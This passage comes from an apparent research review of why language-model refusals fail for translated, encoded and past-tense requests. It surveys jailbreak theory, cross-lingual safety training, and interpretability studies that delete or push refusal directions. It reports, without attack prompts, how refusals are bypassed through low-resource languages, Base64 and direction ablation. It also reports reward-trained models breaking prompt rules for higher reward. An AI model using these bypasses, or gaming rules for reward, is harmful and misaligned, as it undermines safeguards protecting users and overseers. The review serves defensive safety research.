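| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
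|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Safe (avoids marked regions) | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (withstands disturbances) | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.77 | 16.93 |

The language model copied the safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks its error was about 50 percent higher with the safe teacher. This error measures how far the model's behavior is from the teacher's and does not count unsafe actions. A model that copies a safe teacher imperfectly may still behave more safely than one that copies an unsafe teacher well.

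These findings are about new tasks, but translating or encoding a request does not change the task. The proposed mechanism relies on the right behavior changing sharply from one task to the next. It does not apply easily when only the form of a request changes, because a harmful request should be refused in every form. The mechanism could help explain why refusals fail for kinds of harm missing from the safety data, but for requests in Base64 or Igbo the findings are at most suggestive.

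### A statistical account of jailbreaking

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) gives a theoretical reason why safety training might never remove harmful answers completely. It divides a prompt into a concept, such as "a tutorial on making a cake", and a query, the wording that asks about it. A user trying to get around a refusal can change the query but not the concept. Translations and encodings fit this division well because they change only how the concept is expressed.

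The account assumes that the concept alone determines which replies are possible, and that the query only changes how likely each one is. It also assumes that a safety-trained model still gives mostly meaningful replies, and that harmful replies remain possible even if they have become rare. Finally, it assumes that changing the query can shift the model's probabilities over replies toward harm by up to a distance ε.

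A prompt counts as a jailbreak if the total probability of harmful replies reaches a small threshold p. Su and colleagues treat the trained model as a random draw from the models that training could have produced. They prove that the user finds a jailbreak with a probability of at least

1 − γ × (1 − Φ(k + ε√(n − 1))).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. There are n possible replies, of which h are harmful, and k is approximately (h − 1 − (n − 1)p) ÷ √((n − 1)p(1 − p)). The term γ measures how densely the models that training could produce cluster in the safest region, compared with models spread evenly over all possible outputs.

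The guaranteed chance of a jailbreak depends heavily on γ. In an invented example, let n be 1,001, h be 31, p be 5 percent and ε be 0.1, and treat the approximation for k as exact. Then k is −2.90, the shift adds 3.16, and Φ(0.26) is about 0.60. If γ is 1, the user has at least about a 60 percent chance of finding a jailbreak. The guaranteed chance falls below 1 percent when γ is 2.5, and for larger γ the formula gives no guarantee.

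Safety training is meant to make models cluster in the safest region, which raises γ. The theorem's title, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", is stronger than what the formula establishes, because the formula does not determine how far training can raise γ. Su and colleagues argue that training can't raise it far enough, because people can't write nearly enough safe examples to match all the possible harmful replies. But a model can give nearly all its probability to a single sentence of refusal, however many harmful replies are possible.

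Preference tuning keeps a model useful by penalizing it for moving too far from its earlier version, but that version still gives harmful replies some probability. Su and colleagues changed the penalty for harmful requests only, comparing the model with what its earlier version would have said if a short safety instruction had come before the request. Averaged over 11 ways of making harmful requests from HarmBench, the attack success rate fell from 42.0 percent with ordinary direct preference optimization to 37.0 percent. The score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6.

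The improvement suggests that the penalty preserves some harmful behavior, though most of the harmful answers remained. The account gives every change of query the same limit ε and has no term for how familiar a form is, so it cannot explain why some forms work better than others, such as why GPT-4 failed far more often in Zulu than in Italian.

### Training in English only

Researchers can measure how far refusals carry over by training a model in one language and testing it in others. Two studies from 2024 found that preference tuning in English carries over to other languages. In one of them, *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach used English examples to teach models to prefer non-toxic text. Across 17 languages, the rate of toxic continuations from mGPT, a small multilingual model, fell from 46.8 percent to 3.9 percent. How well a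 model matched sentences in a language with their English translations predicted how well the tuning transferred to that language. This supports the idea that behavior carries over between two forms of text to the extent that a model represents them alike.

*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang and colleagues) studied preference tuning for general reply quality and also found benefits in languages outside the training data. Neither study measured whether a model refuses a harmful request in another language, which is a different skill from continuing a text without insults or writing a better answer to an ordinary question.

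Krasnodębska and colleagues measured refusals and built RefusEU, a set of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal to prefer and a harmful answer to reject. They class English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource languages, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource. Even Latvian has far more text online than Igbo, so the study covers a narrower range of resource levels than the labels suggest.

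The study used versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B whose refusals others had already removed by deleting the refusal direction from their activations. It then trained these models with direct preference optimization on different mixes of languages. Two classifier models judged the replies to 1,400 test requests in each language, and GPT-4o mini settled disagreements.

| Training data | Examples | 8B: all 12 languages | 8B: low-resource | 70B: all 12 languages | 70B: low-resource |
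|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.4% | 59.0% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| Eleven languages, no English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.5% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training only in English is insufficient. This held for their 70B model, which after English-only training still gave harmful answers to 19.8 percent of the requests in Slovenian and 13.5 percent in Slovak, compared with 1.5 and 0.7 percent after training on all 12 languages. But their 8B model was slightly safer on average after English-only training than after training on all 12, which does not support the conclusion.

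The table also shows that English-only training removed more than 90 percent of the 70B model's harmful answers, and most of them even in Slovenian. It used one-twelfth as many examples as training on all 12 languages, so some of the remaining gap may come from the amount of data. A run with 34,668 English examples would have shown how much of the gap this explains.

In a separate set of runs, the researchers trained the 8B model on one language at a time, using the same number of examples in each run, so the amount of data can't explain the differences in the results. Averaged over the 12 test languages, the attack success rate was 2.5 percent after training in English, 3.5 percent after French and 20.8 percent after Latvian. The model trained in Latvian gave harmful answers to 35 percent of the English requests. Transfer was often better between related languages. After training in Czech,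 the rate was 3.9 percent in Polish and 15.5 percent in Italian.

Refusals therefore seem to carry over best from a language that the model knows well. In the toy model, if the model detects harm less reliably in Latvian, training in Latvian would give harm less weight, and the smaller weight would also affect English. This explanation fits Shen and colleagues' finding that training in a single low-resource language helped neither group of languages, but Krasnodębska's team did not test the explanation.

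The 8B model may have done better than the 70B model with English-only training because it often answered in English, where it could reuse the refusals it had learned. The share of its replies in the language of the question dropped by nearly 40 percent for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, while the 70B model nearly always replied in the user's language. This explanation would fit earlier results, in which models gave harmful answers more often when they had to reply in Base64, Chinese or Hindi. However, the two Llama models also differ in size and in how other people modified them.

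All of RefusEU's preferred answers are refusals, so a model could score well by refusing everything. The researchers tested general knowledge, which hardly changed, and the fluency of replies to 50 simple writing requests in each language. They did not test whether models refuse harmless requests that look alarming. The test requests came from the same process as the training requests, with the same 14 categories of harm and 10 styles, so the experiment tests little beyond a change of language.

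When Krasnodębska and colleagues tested the models on two public toxicity benchmarks, toxicity rates fell from about 20 percent to less than 5 percent with every mix of training languages, including English alone. This largely resolves the apparent conflict with Li, Yong and Bach, who also measured toxicity. Avoiding toxic text seems to carry over from English almost completely, while refusing harmful requests carries over less completely, with the largest gaps in languages with fewer resources.

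### Training on rules stated in the prompt

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Xinjie Shen, 2026) tested a different kind of safety. (Xinjie Shen did not work on the 2024 Llama 2 study, which Lingfeng Shen led.) Qwen3.5-4B did simulated office work with tools under rules stated in the prompt, such as a limit on how many requests it could send to an outside service. Breaking a rule could earn a higher reward than any way of following it. Xinjie Shen calls this rule-breaking way to earn reward a shortcut, a word that can also mean a misleading feature of the training data.

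The researcher trained one version of the model with reinforcement learning on the task reward alone. The other version also lost a fixed amount of reward for each run in which it broke a rule, no matter how many times. The researcher then gave both versions 24 new tasks, with the rules in their original wording and in an equivalent rewording, and counted the runs in which the model gained by breaking a rule.

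| Model | Original wording | Reworded rules |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6 of 144 | 4 of 144 |
| Trained on task reward only | 68 of 144 | 67 of 144 |
| Trained with a penalty for breaking rules | 0 of 144 | 1 of 144 |

The learned caution and the learned rule-breaking both carried over almost perfectly to new wordings of the rules. Both results are easier to achieve than refusing a translated request. The rules were in the prompt each time, so the model only had to read and apply them, whereas a model usually has to refuse a harmful request without a rule in the prompt. The reworded rules were also in ordinary English, which the model already knew.

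Carryover was weaker when the task itself changed. Xinjie Shen trained a model to repair and certify software, using the penalty, and then gave it budget-allocation tasks. It broke a rule in 39 of 62 runs, the same as the untrained model, while a model trained on task reward alone broke a rule in 46. So the penalty prevented the increase in rule-breaking that task training caused, but it didn't make the model more careful than it was at the start. Slutzky and colleagues found a similar pattern with new tasks.

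The table sets the training studies side by side, including a small experiment with a model that reasons, described below.

| Study | Behavior trained | Change at test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Yong and Bach | Avoiding toxic text | English to 17 languages | Toxic continuations fell from 46.8% to 3.9% |
| Dang and colleagues | Better replies in general | To languages outside the training data | Some improvement carried over |
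| Krasnodębska and colleagues, 70B model | Refusing harmful requests | English to 11 other European languages | Harmful answers fell from 67.9% to 5.1% on average, but only to 19.8% in Slovenian |
| Xinjie Shen | Following rules in the prompt | New English wording | 1 profitable violation in 144 runs |
| Al Sahili | Refusing after reasoning about a policy | English to four other languages | Safe replies rose from 37% to 66% on average, and to 83% with translated training |

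### Training models to reason over a written policy

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., OpenAI, 2024) describes a method that teaches a model the text of a safety policy and trains it to reason about that policy before it answers. The training prompts leave out the policy, so the model has to recall it, but the judge that gives the reward in reinforcement learning has access to it. Reflection AI later trained Beam in a similar way, also leaving the policy out of the prompts.

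OpenAI removed encoded and non-English requests from a model's safety training data to test whether it would still refuse harmful requests in those forms. The model resisted them about as well as one trained on all the data, and much better than one without safety training. This is the most direct evidence that refusals can carry over to forms missing from safety training. However, OpenAI developed the training method itself, and no outside group appears to have repeated the test on the same models.

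The toy model suggests that reasoning could help because a model that restates a Base64 or Igbo request in plain English puts it in a form that its safety training covered. Even the mixed rule would then lead to a refusal. Restating a past-tense request in English does not remove the past tense, however, and the model may still conclude that the question is about history. Results from outside OpenAI fit this distinction, although they predate the paper. In those tests, OpenAI's o1 models, which reason about its policies, answered most of the harmful past-tense requests within 20 tries. OpenAI's tests of o3 in 2025 still found failures on Base64, so restating a request does not fully protect against encodings either.

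OpenAI also used deliberative alignment for gpt-oss-20b. Of the seven existing models that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested on RefusEU, it had the lowest attack success rates, at most 2 percent in any of the 12 languages. It almost always refused with the same short English sentence, whatever the language of the request. This outside result is an encouraging sign that refusals can carry over between languages, but the makeup of the model's safety data is not public, so we can't tell from this test whether its safety training already covered these languages. Neuwinger and colleagues found that the model refused 31.8 percent of harmless prompts, which suggests that general caution accounts for part of the low rate.

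Al Sahili (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, tested a related method in a five-week course project, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 examples of reasoning about a safety policy. The model normally reasons in the user's language. On one test of harmful requests in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi, a Llama 3 judge rated 37.4 percent of the replies safe before training and 66.0 percent after training on the English examples. Translating the training requests raised the rate to 80.5 percent, and translating the reasoning as well raised it to 82.6 percent.

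Al Sahili emphasizes the translated reasoning, but most of the gain over English-only training came from translating the requests. A second test showed the same pattern, with scores of 75.4, 83.2 and 84.2 percent after the three kinds of training. The translated sets may also have been larger, in which case the effect of language can't be separated from the effect of having more data, as in RefusEU.

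The project used one small model and only an automatic judge, so it can't settle whether OpenAI's result holds elsewhere. It does show that training on policy-based reasoning in English does not by itself make refusals equally reliable in other languages. One possible reason is that this model reasons in Thai when a user writes in Thai, and so never restates the request in the language of its safety examples. Al Sahili's results don't settle this, because one training condition paired translated requests with English reasoning, but the write-up does not report which language the model reasoned in when it answered the test requests.

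## What happens inside the model when a refusal fails

Replies alone can't show whether a model failed to detect the harm in a request or detected it and answered anyway. Researchers who can download a model's weights have therefore examined its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

### Measuring harm in activations

A chat model processes text in a few dozen layers, each of which updates a list of several thousand numbers for every token. The list for the last token draws on all the tokens before it, so researchers often treat it as a summary of the whole request.

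To find where harm shows up in these numbers, researchers run a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the model and average the lists in each set. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the line from the typical harmless request to the typical harmful one. Dividing by its length gives a direction v of length 1, the harmfulness direction. A new request x with activations h(x) then gets the score

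s(x) = h(x) · v,

which multiplies each number in h(x) by the matching number in v and adds up the results. The higher the score, the further the request lies toward the harmful side.

The table shows an invented model that keeps only two numbers per token.

| Requests | Average activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, in English | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Harmful, in English | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Harmless, in Swahili | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
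| Harmful, in Swahili | (3, 2) | 3.4 |

The English averages differ by (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the model refuses any request that scores above 3.9, halfway between the two English scores. It then refuses the typical harmful request in English but answers the one in Swahili, even though the Swahili request scores far above a harmless one. The toy model's mixed rule failed the same way in Igbo.

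### Testing a direction by changing it

A score that rises with harm may still have no effect on the model's reply. To test this, researchers change the activations while the model runs and see whether its replies change. They either push the activations along a direction or delete the part that lies along it. If pushing makes the model refuse harmless requests and deleting makes it stop refusing harmful ones, the direction affects refusals, and researchers call it a refusal direction.

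Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran this test on several chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, but they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers after the researchers deleted one direction. Pushing the models' activations along the same direction made them refuse harmless requests. The researchers computed the direction by subtracting averages, as in the example, so one direction can both indicate harm and control refusal.

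More than one direction inside the model can probably control refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of such directions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) also reject the single-direction account in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

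Software that runs a chat model wraps each request in fixed markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the request with those at the last closing marker. Earlier work had mostly used activations at the closing markers.

The most informative requests were those that a model handled wrongly. At the end of the request, the model's internal representation depended mainly on whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer were represented close to the harmful ones it refused, and harmless requests that it refused were close to the harmless ones it answered. At the closing markers that follow the request, the representation depended mainly on whether the model was about to refuse, so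 the harmful requests it would answer were close to the harmless ones. Without these markers, Llama 3 refused 58.9 percent of harmful requests instead of 96.0 percent, and the other two models also refused less.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at one position and a refusal direction at the other, and found the two only weakly related (a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Pushing Llama 3 along the harmfulness direction made it refuse up to 94 percent of harmless requests, and pushing it along the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models.

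Since both pushes could produce refusals, the researchers needed a task in which they would have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the right reply is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Pushing the model along the harmfulness direction changed its reply to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No". So the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgment of the request, and the refusal direction mostly made it produce words of refusal.

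Zhao and colleagues then examined harmful requests that known methods had got past the models' refusals. Some methods lowered the refusal signal and sometimes left the harm signal high. Rewording a request to make it more persuasive sometimes lowered the harm signal too, so the model represented the request as harmless.

The researchers also used the harm signal as a filter. Among plainly worded harmful requests that the models had answered, it flagged 93.9 percent in Llama 2, 59.3 percent in Llama 3 and 54.6 percent in Qwen2. Some of the misses may come from the cutoff of zero, which the researchers chose for simplicity and said might not be the right one. For the persuasive rewordings, the filter flagged between 41.6 and 75.0 percent. These figures support the idea that a model can register harm and still answer, but many of the failures had no clear harm signal.

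Further training on 50 to 400 examples of answering harmful requests affected the two signals differently. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harm signal for those requests hardly changed.

### A refusal direction shared across languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, asked whether each language has its own refusal direction. They built a dataset, PolyRefuse, by using Google Translate to put English requests into 13 other languages, with 572 harmful test requests in each. They used the WildGuard classifier to determine whether each reply was a refusal.

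The researchers computed a refusal direction from English requests and deleted it while the models answered in other languages. Every model they tested then answered many more harmful requests in every language. Deleting a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests worked nearly as well. The models then answered about 90 percent or more of the harmful requests in most languages. When the researchers instead pushed Gemma-2 9B's activations along the English direction, it stopped answering harmful requests in most languages, though in Yoruba the share it answered fell only from 58 to 28 percent.

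Refusals fail much more often in some languages than in others, even though they seem to depend on nearly the same direction in all these languages. Without any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.9 percent of the harmful requests in English, 3.5 percent in German and 82.9 percent in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues propose that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, so harmful requests produce a weaker refusal signal. In the models' internal representations, harmful requests that got an answer lay between the refused ones and the harmless ones.

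Wang and colleagues measured the separation between harmful and harmless requests with the silhouette score, which compares each request's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. A score of 1 means that the groups are far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. In Llama 3.1 the score was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba. English has the clearest separation, as the explanation predicts, but Yoruba scores higher than German even though Llama's refusals almost never fail in German. The score is therefore a poor guide to which languages are unsafe. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's higher score to its harmful requests being tightly bunched, which raises the score without moving them away from the harmless ones.

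### Harmful requests that score too low

Aziz and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by scoring requests in many languages along one harmfulness direction. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped these by their share of Common Crawl, using Deng and colleagues' cutoffs. Ten languages are high-resource, six (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) are low-resource, and the other seven, including Arabic, Korean and Hindi, fall between. Three open models each replied once, without random sampling, to 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in every language. GPT-4o mini judged which replies were refusals.

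| Model | Harmful refused: high-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Harmless refused: low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

Refusals of harmful requests fell by half between the high- and low-resource languages, while refusals of harmless ones rose from about 1 to about 10 percent. In the low-resource languages, 56.1 percent of replies to harmful requests were not refusals, but not all of these were harmful answers, because the judge was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals. The gap remained when Qwen3Guard, which supports four of the low-resource languages, was the judge instead. The average refusal rates for harmful requests in those four languages changed by less than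 4 percentage points.

The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages together, using the activations at the final token of each prompt. Deleting it in the middle layers cut the refusal rate for harmful requests in those languages to almost zero in Qwen and below 15 percent in the other two models. The direction therefore affects whether the models refuse, as well as registering harm.

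Next they scored the requests in every language along this one direction and computed the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In most languages the AUC was above 0.85, and even the lowest values were far above chance. Several combinations of model and language had a high AUC but a low refusal rate.

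The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but whether a model refuses seems to depend on how high they are. In all three models, harmful requests scored lower on average in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones. When the researchers pushed activations along the direction, refusals returned in the low-resource languages, but this took a larger push than in the high-resource ones. The models still answered some requests after the largest push.

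Aziz and colleagues conclude that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of these failures, and their data support this. Their title makes the stronger claim that these are "action failures, not representation failures". The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from test sets about crime and abuse, so a direction could separate the two by subject matter without distinguishing harmful from harmless requests. Harmless requests about the same subjects would have made a harder test.

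The models' grasp of these languages was also very weak. The researchers gave them a multiple-choice general knowledge exam in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba to check that the method did no damage. Before any intervention, the models scored between 23.0 and 34.5 percent, while guessing among the four options gives 25. A model this weak in Amharic might still recognize a few words that mark a request as being about weapons, and that would be enough for a high AUC even if the model didn't understand the request. Understanding the request is one of the conditions for mismatched generalization. Earlier comprehension audits found the same weakness in other small models.

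Where the researchers took their measurements also matters. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the final token of a prompt reflects the model's coming decision to refuse or answer more than it reflects the harm in the request, so a low score there may partly reflect that the model is about to answer. Measuring at the end of the request itself might show the harm more clearly.

### Recalibrating with a few examples

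If harmful requests in Khmer score higher than harmless ones but too low to trigger a refusal, a threshold set for Khmer should help without new training. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two harmful and harmless examples in a language often improved a classifier based on the high-resource direction. Computing a new direction from the same few examples usually worked less well.

The researchers built this into a method that changes the model's activations as it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. A small classifier scores each request along ten directions drawn from the high-resource languages. If it labels the request harmful, the method pushes the activations along the harmfulness direction, which makes a refusal more likely. If it labels the request harmless, the method removes that direction from the activations, which makes an unnecessary refusal less likely. The researchers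 fitted the classifier on 200 harmful and 200 harmless examples from each high-resource language, and in the full version they added 32 of each from the target language.

The table gives refusal selectivity in points, averaged over the six low-resource languages. The last column gives the unmodified models' selectivity in the high-resource languages, calculated here from the refusal rates.

| Model | Unmodified | Classifier from high-resource languages only | With 64 target-language examples | Unmodified, high-resource languages |
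|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 | 82.9 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 | 86.8 |

With examples from the target language, the models refused 67.2 percent of harmful requests and 12.7 percent of harmless ones, for an average selectivity of 54.5 points. Aziz and colleagues gave the same data to two existing methods that also push activations at run time. CAST, which pushes only when a request meets a learned condition, reached 33.6 points, slightly below the unmodified models. AdaSteer, which adjusts the strength of the push to each request, reached 6.8 points. It raised refusals of harmful requests but also refused 52.8 percent of the harmless ones. The researchers had to adapt both methods to this setting, so the comparison may understate how well they work.

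Llama's figures are the best evidence that scores shift between languages. The method made Llama worse when the threshold was learned only from high-resource languages, but adding 64 examples from the target language more than reversed the loss. Qwen and Gemma got most of their gain without any examples from the target language. Even so, Qwen and Llama remained only about half as selective as they were in high-resource languages.

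The remaining failures differed by model. In Gemma, 93.7 percent were harmful requests that the classifier had taken for harmless, so a better classifier could fix most of them. In Qwen, 67.8 percent were requests that the classifier had caught but Qwen didn't refuse even after the push. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two kinds. Qwen's problem was clearest in Amharic, where the classifier caught 83.6 percent of the harmful requests but Qwen still failed to refuse more than half of all harmful requests. Some of Qwen's failures may be garbled text, which the judge counts as non-refusals. Others may occur because the later layers don't turn the signal into a refusal in Amharic at all, which no threshold can correct.

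PolyRefuse is machine-translated, so the researchers also tested the method on IndoSafety, a set of harmful requests in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau that native speakers wrote or edited. The models refused 6.0 to 16.2 percent of these requests without the method and 60.4 to 88.7 percent with it. IndoSafety has no harmless requests, so this test can't show whether the models got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just refused more of both.

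### Four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reached a much bleaker conclusion for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They started with English questions that a model should not answer. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the questions, then wrote a second version of each to suit the local culture. The researchers tested Mistral, Llama, Qwen2.5 and AfriqueQwen models, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

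For each language they computed the difference between the average harmful and the average harmless request, and asked how much of the English difference it contained:

retained share = (r_language · r_English) ÷ (r_English · r_English).

The retained share is the gap in average harmfulness score between harmful and harmless prompts in a given language, divided by the same gap in English. Both gaps are measured along the English direction. In the invented example, the gap is 2.8 in Swahili and 5 in English, so the retained share is 56 percent.

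The real shares were below 10 percent for every language and model except Swahili in Llama, where they were 27 percent for the literal translations and 28 percent for the localized ones. Many of the shares were negative, which means that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones. Oppong and colleagues read this as evidence against a language-independent sense of harm, at least for the languages they studied.

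Local wording was not the main cause. The harmful-minus-harmless differences for the literal and localized versions pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.996. Both differences subtract the same harmless average, which somewhat inflates the similarities, but the retained shares were also low for both versions.

The study shows that the English signal is weak in these languages, but not that this weakness causes the failures, because it did not push activations along any direction or delete one. Poor comprehension could cause both the weak signal and the failures. Native speakers who read the models' outputs found repetition, replies in the wrong language and corrupted Amharic script. The tokenizer breaks Amharic into many small fragments, and the researchers think this may distort the activations before any safety mechanism acts. They also describe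 a fluent Swahili reply from Mistral that carried out a harmful request, which poor comprehension is unlikely to explain.

As a check on behavior, they calculated the probability that the models would begin a response with one of a set of standard refusal phrases in English or the target language, which averaged about 1 percent. This figure doesn't measure how often the models refused, since a model can refuse in many other words. In Aziz and colleagues' study, the judge classified Llama 3.1's responses to 38.6 percent of harmful Swahili requests as refusals.

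### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in Wang and colleagues' study, and it was also the exception to their findings. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated their procedure on Qwen2.5 14B with three more languages, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. On a published scale of language resources from 0 to 5, Belarusian is in class 3, Yoruba in class 2, and the other two in class 1. Ivanova translated the requests with Google's paid translation service.

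The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered, as judged by WildGuard.

| Language | Unmodified | English direction deleted | Pushed along English direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% | 0.065 |

The model behaved much the same in Belarusian as in English. In Bashkir and Tajik it already refused rarely, so deleting the direction could raise compliance by only a few points. Ivanova allowed for this by dividing each rise by the largest rise possible. For Tajik, this gives (99.1 − 92.0) ÷ (100 − 92.0), or 89 percent. The few refusals the model gave in Tajik therefore depended mostly on the English direction.

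Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik requests had much less effect than the Belarusian one. Deleting the Belarusian direction raised the English rate to 93.2 percent, while deleting the Tajik one raised it to 33.2 percent and deleting the Bashkir one left it at 5.9 percent. Ivanova concludes that refusal directions transfer from languages in which the model already refuses, and that languages in which it rarely refuses don't yield a usable direction. This fits Aziz and colleagues' finding that a few examples are more useful for adjusting a direction from a high-resource language than for computing a new one.

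The study used a single model. Ivanova, who reviewed the translations, is fluent in Russian and has some background in Turkish and Farsi. Her language skills helped least with Bashkir.

### Do the studies conflict?

Ivanova's results and those of Aziz and colleagues fit together fairly well. The model may be able to distinguish harmful Tajik requests from harmless ones despite her low silhouette scores. A silhouette score reflects overall distance, which includes everything else that differs between requests, while the AUC reflects only their order along one direction. Groups that overlap in general can still be in the right order along that direction. In both studies, Qwen models still answered many harmful requests after a push along the right direction, which suggests that a weak signal is only part of the problem in the languages Qwen handles least well.

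Oppong and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the 23-language study. A retained share of 8 percent is compatible with a high AUC if the scores within each group vary little, but a negative share normally is not, because harmless requests would then tend to score higher than harmful ones. The studies share two languages and two model families. The first column comes from Aziz and colleagues, and the second from Oppong and colleagues' literal translations.

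| Model family and language | Harmful requests refused | Retained share of English signal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Swahili | 38.6% | 27.3% |
| Llama, Amharic | 9.8% | −7.4% |
| Qwen2.5, Swahili | 22.9% | −1.1% |
| Qwen2.5, Amharic | 4.4% | −1.2% |

Aziz and colleagues found an AUC far above chance in all four of these cases, while Oppong and colleagues found a negative signal in three. Differences in method probably account for much of the disagreement. Oppong and colleagues used a direction from English alone and took their main figures from layer 16 of every model. Aziz and colleagues combined ten languages and chose for each model the layer where deletion affected refusals most, which in Llama came well before layer 16. Ivanova found that the Bashkir and Tajik directions most resembled the English one at layers other than the one she had used, so measuring at a fixed layer can miss a signal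 present at others. The two studies also used different requests. Translation quality is an unlikely cause, because native speakers had corrected the translations in the study with the weaker signal.

The studies agree more on behavior. Llama refuses more often in Swahili than in Amharic, and its retained signal is also stronger in Swahili. This is a hint at most, since there are only four cases.

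Results also depend on whether a study measures the refusal signal or adds it. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, presented at a 2026 conference, reports that pushing models along the English refusal direction restored refusals in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. Hausa had some of the weakest signals in Oppong and colleagues' data. Both findings can hold because a request in Hausa may produce almost none of the English signal by itself, while the later layers still turn that signal into a refusal when a researcher adds it. One model, Llama 3 8B, refused every harmless request after the push, until the researchers switched to a narrower intervention.

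In the same study, the method failed for Arabic on every model, although Wang and colleagues had found that the English direction transfers to Arabic. The conference study reports that Qwen2.5 7B refused only 11 percent of harmful Arabic requests before any push, while Aziz and colleagues measured 82.5 percent for the same model. The requests or the scoring must have differed a great deal, and the Arabic result is hard to interpret until someone explains the gap.

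### Past-tense and encoded requests

Almost all of this evidence concerns changes of language. Zhao and colleagues' persuasive rewordings come closest to a change of tense, because they alter the wording of an English request that the model reads easily. With these rewordings, the harm signal sometimes fell along with the refusal signal. But persuasion adds reasons to comply, which a change of tense does not, so the result doesn't carry over directly to tense.

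Park and colleagues' repair targeted a few components inside each model, which suggests that past-tense failures have a traceable cause there. It doesn't show whether the model identifies past-tense requests as harmful, but the summaries of o1's reasoning suggest that o1 sometimes identified them as harmful.

Tense would make a cleaner test than language, because the model's comprehension is not in doubt. Researchers could score each harmful request in the present and past tense along the same harmfulness direction, together with past-tense questions about real history. If the past-tense requests still scored high and the model answered them anyway, the failure would lie in the step from recognizing harm to refusing. If their scores dropped to the level of the history questions, the model would no longer be classifying them as harmful, which might be correct in some cases.

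A model may decode only part of a Base64 string before it starts to reply and decode the rest as it writes. GPT-4 did something like this in 2023 when it wrote out an encoded request in English and then refused it. A harmfulness score taken at the last token of the prompt would miss harm that the model detects only later, so researchers would have to take scores during the reply as well.

### Small and older models

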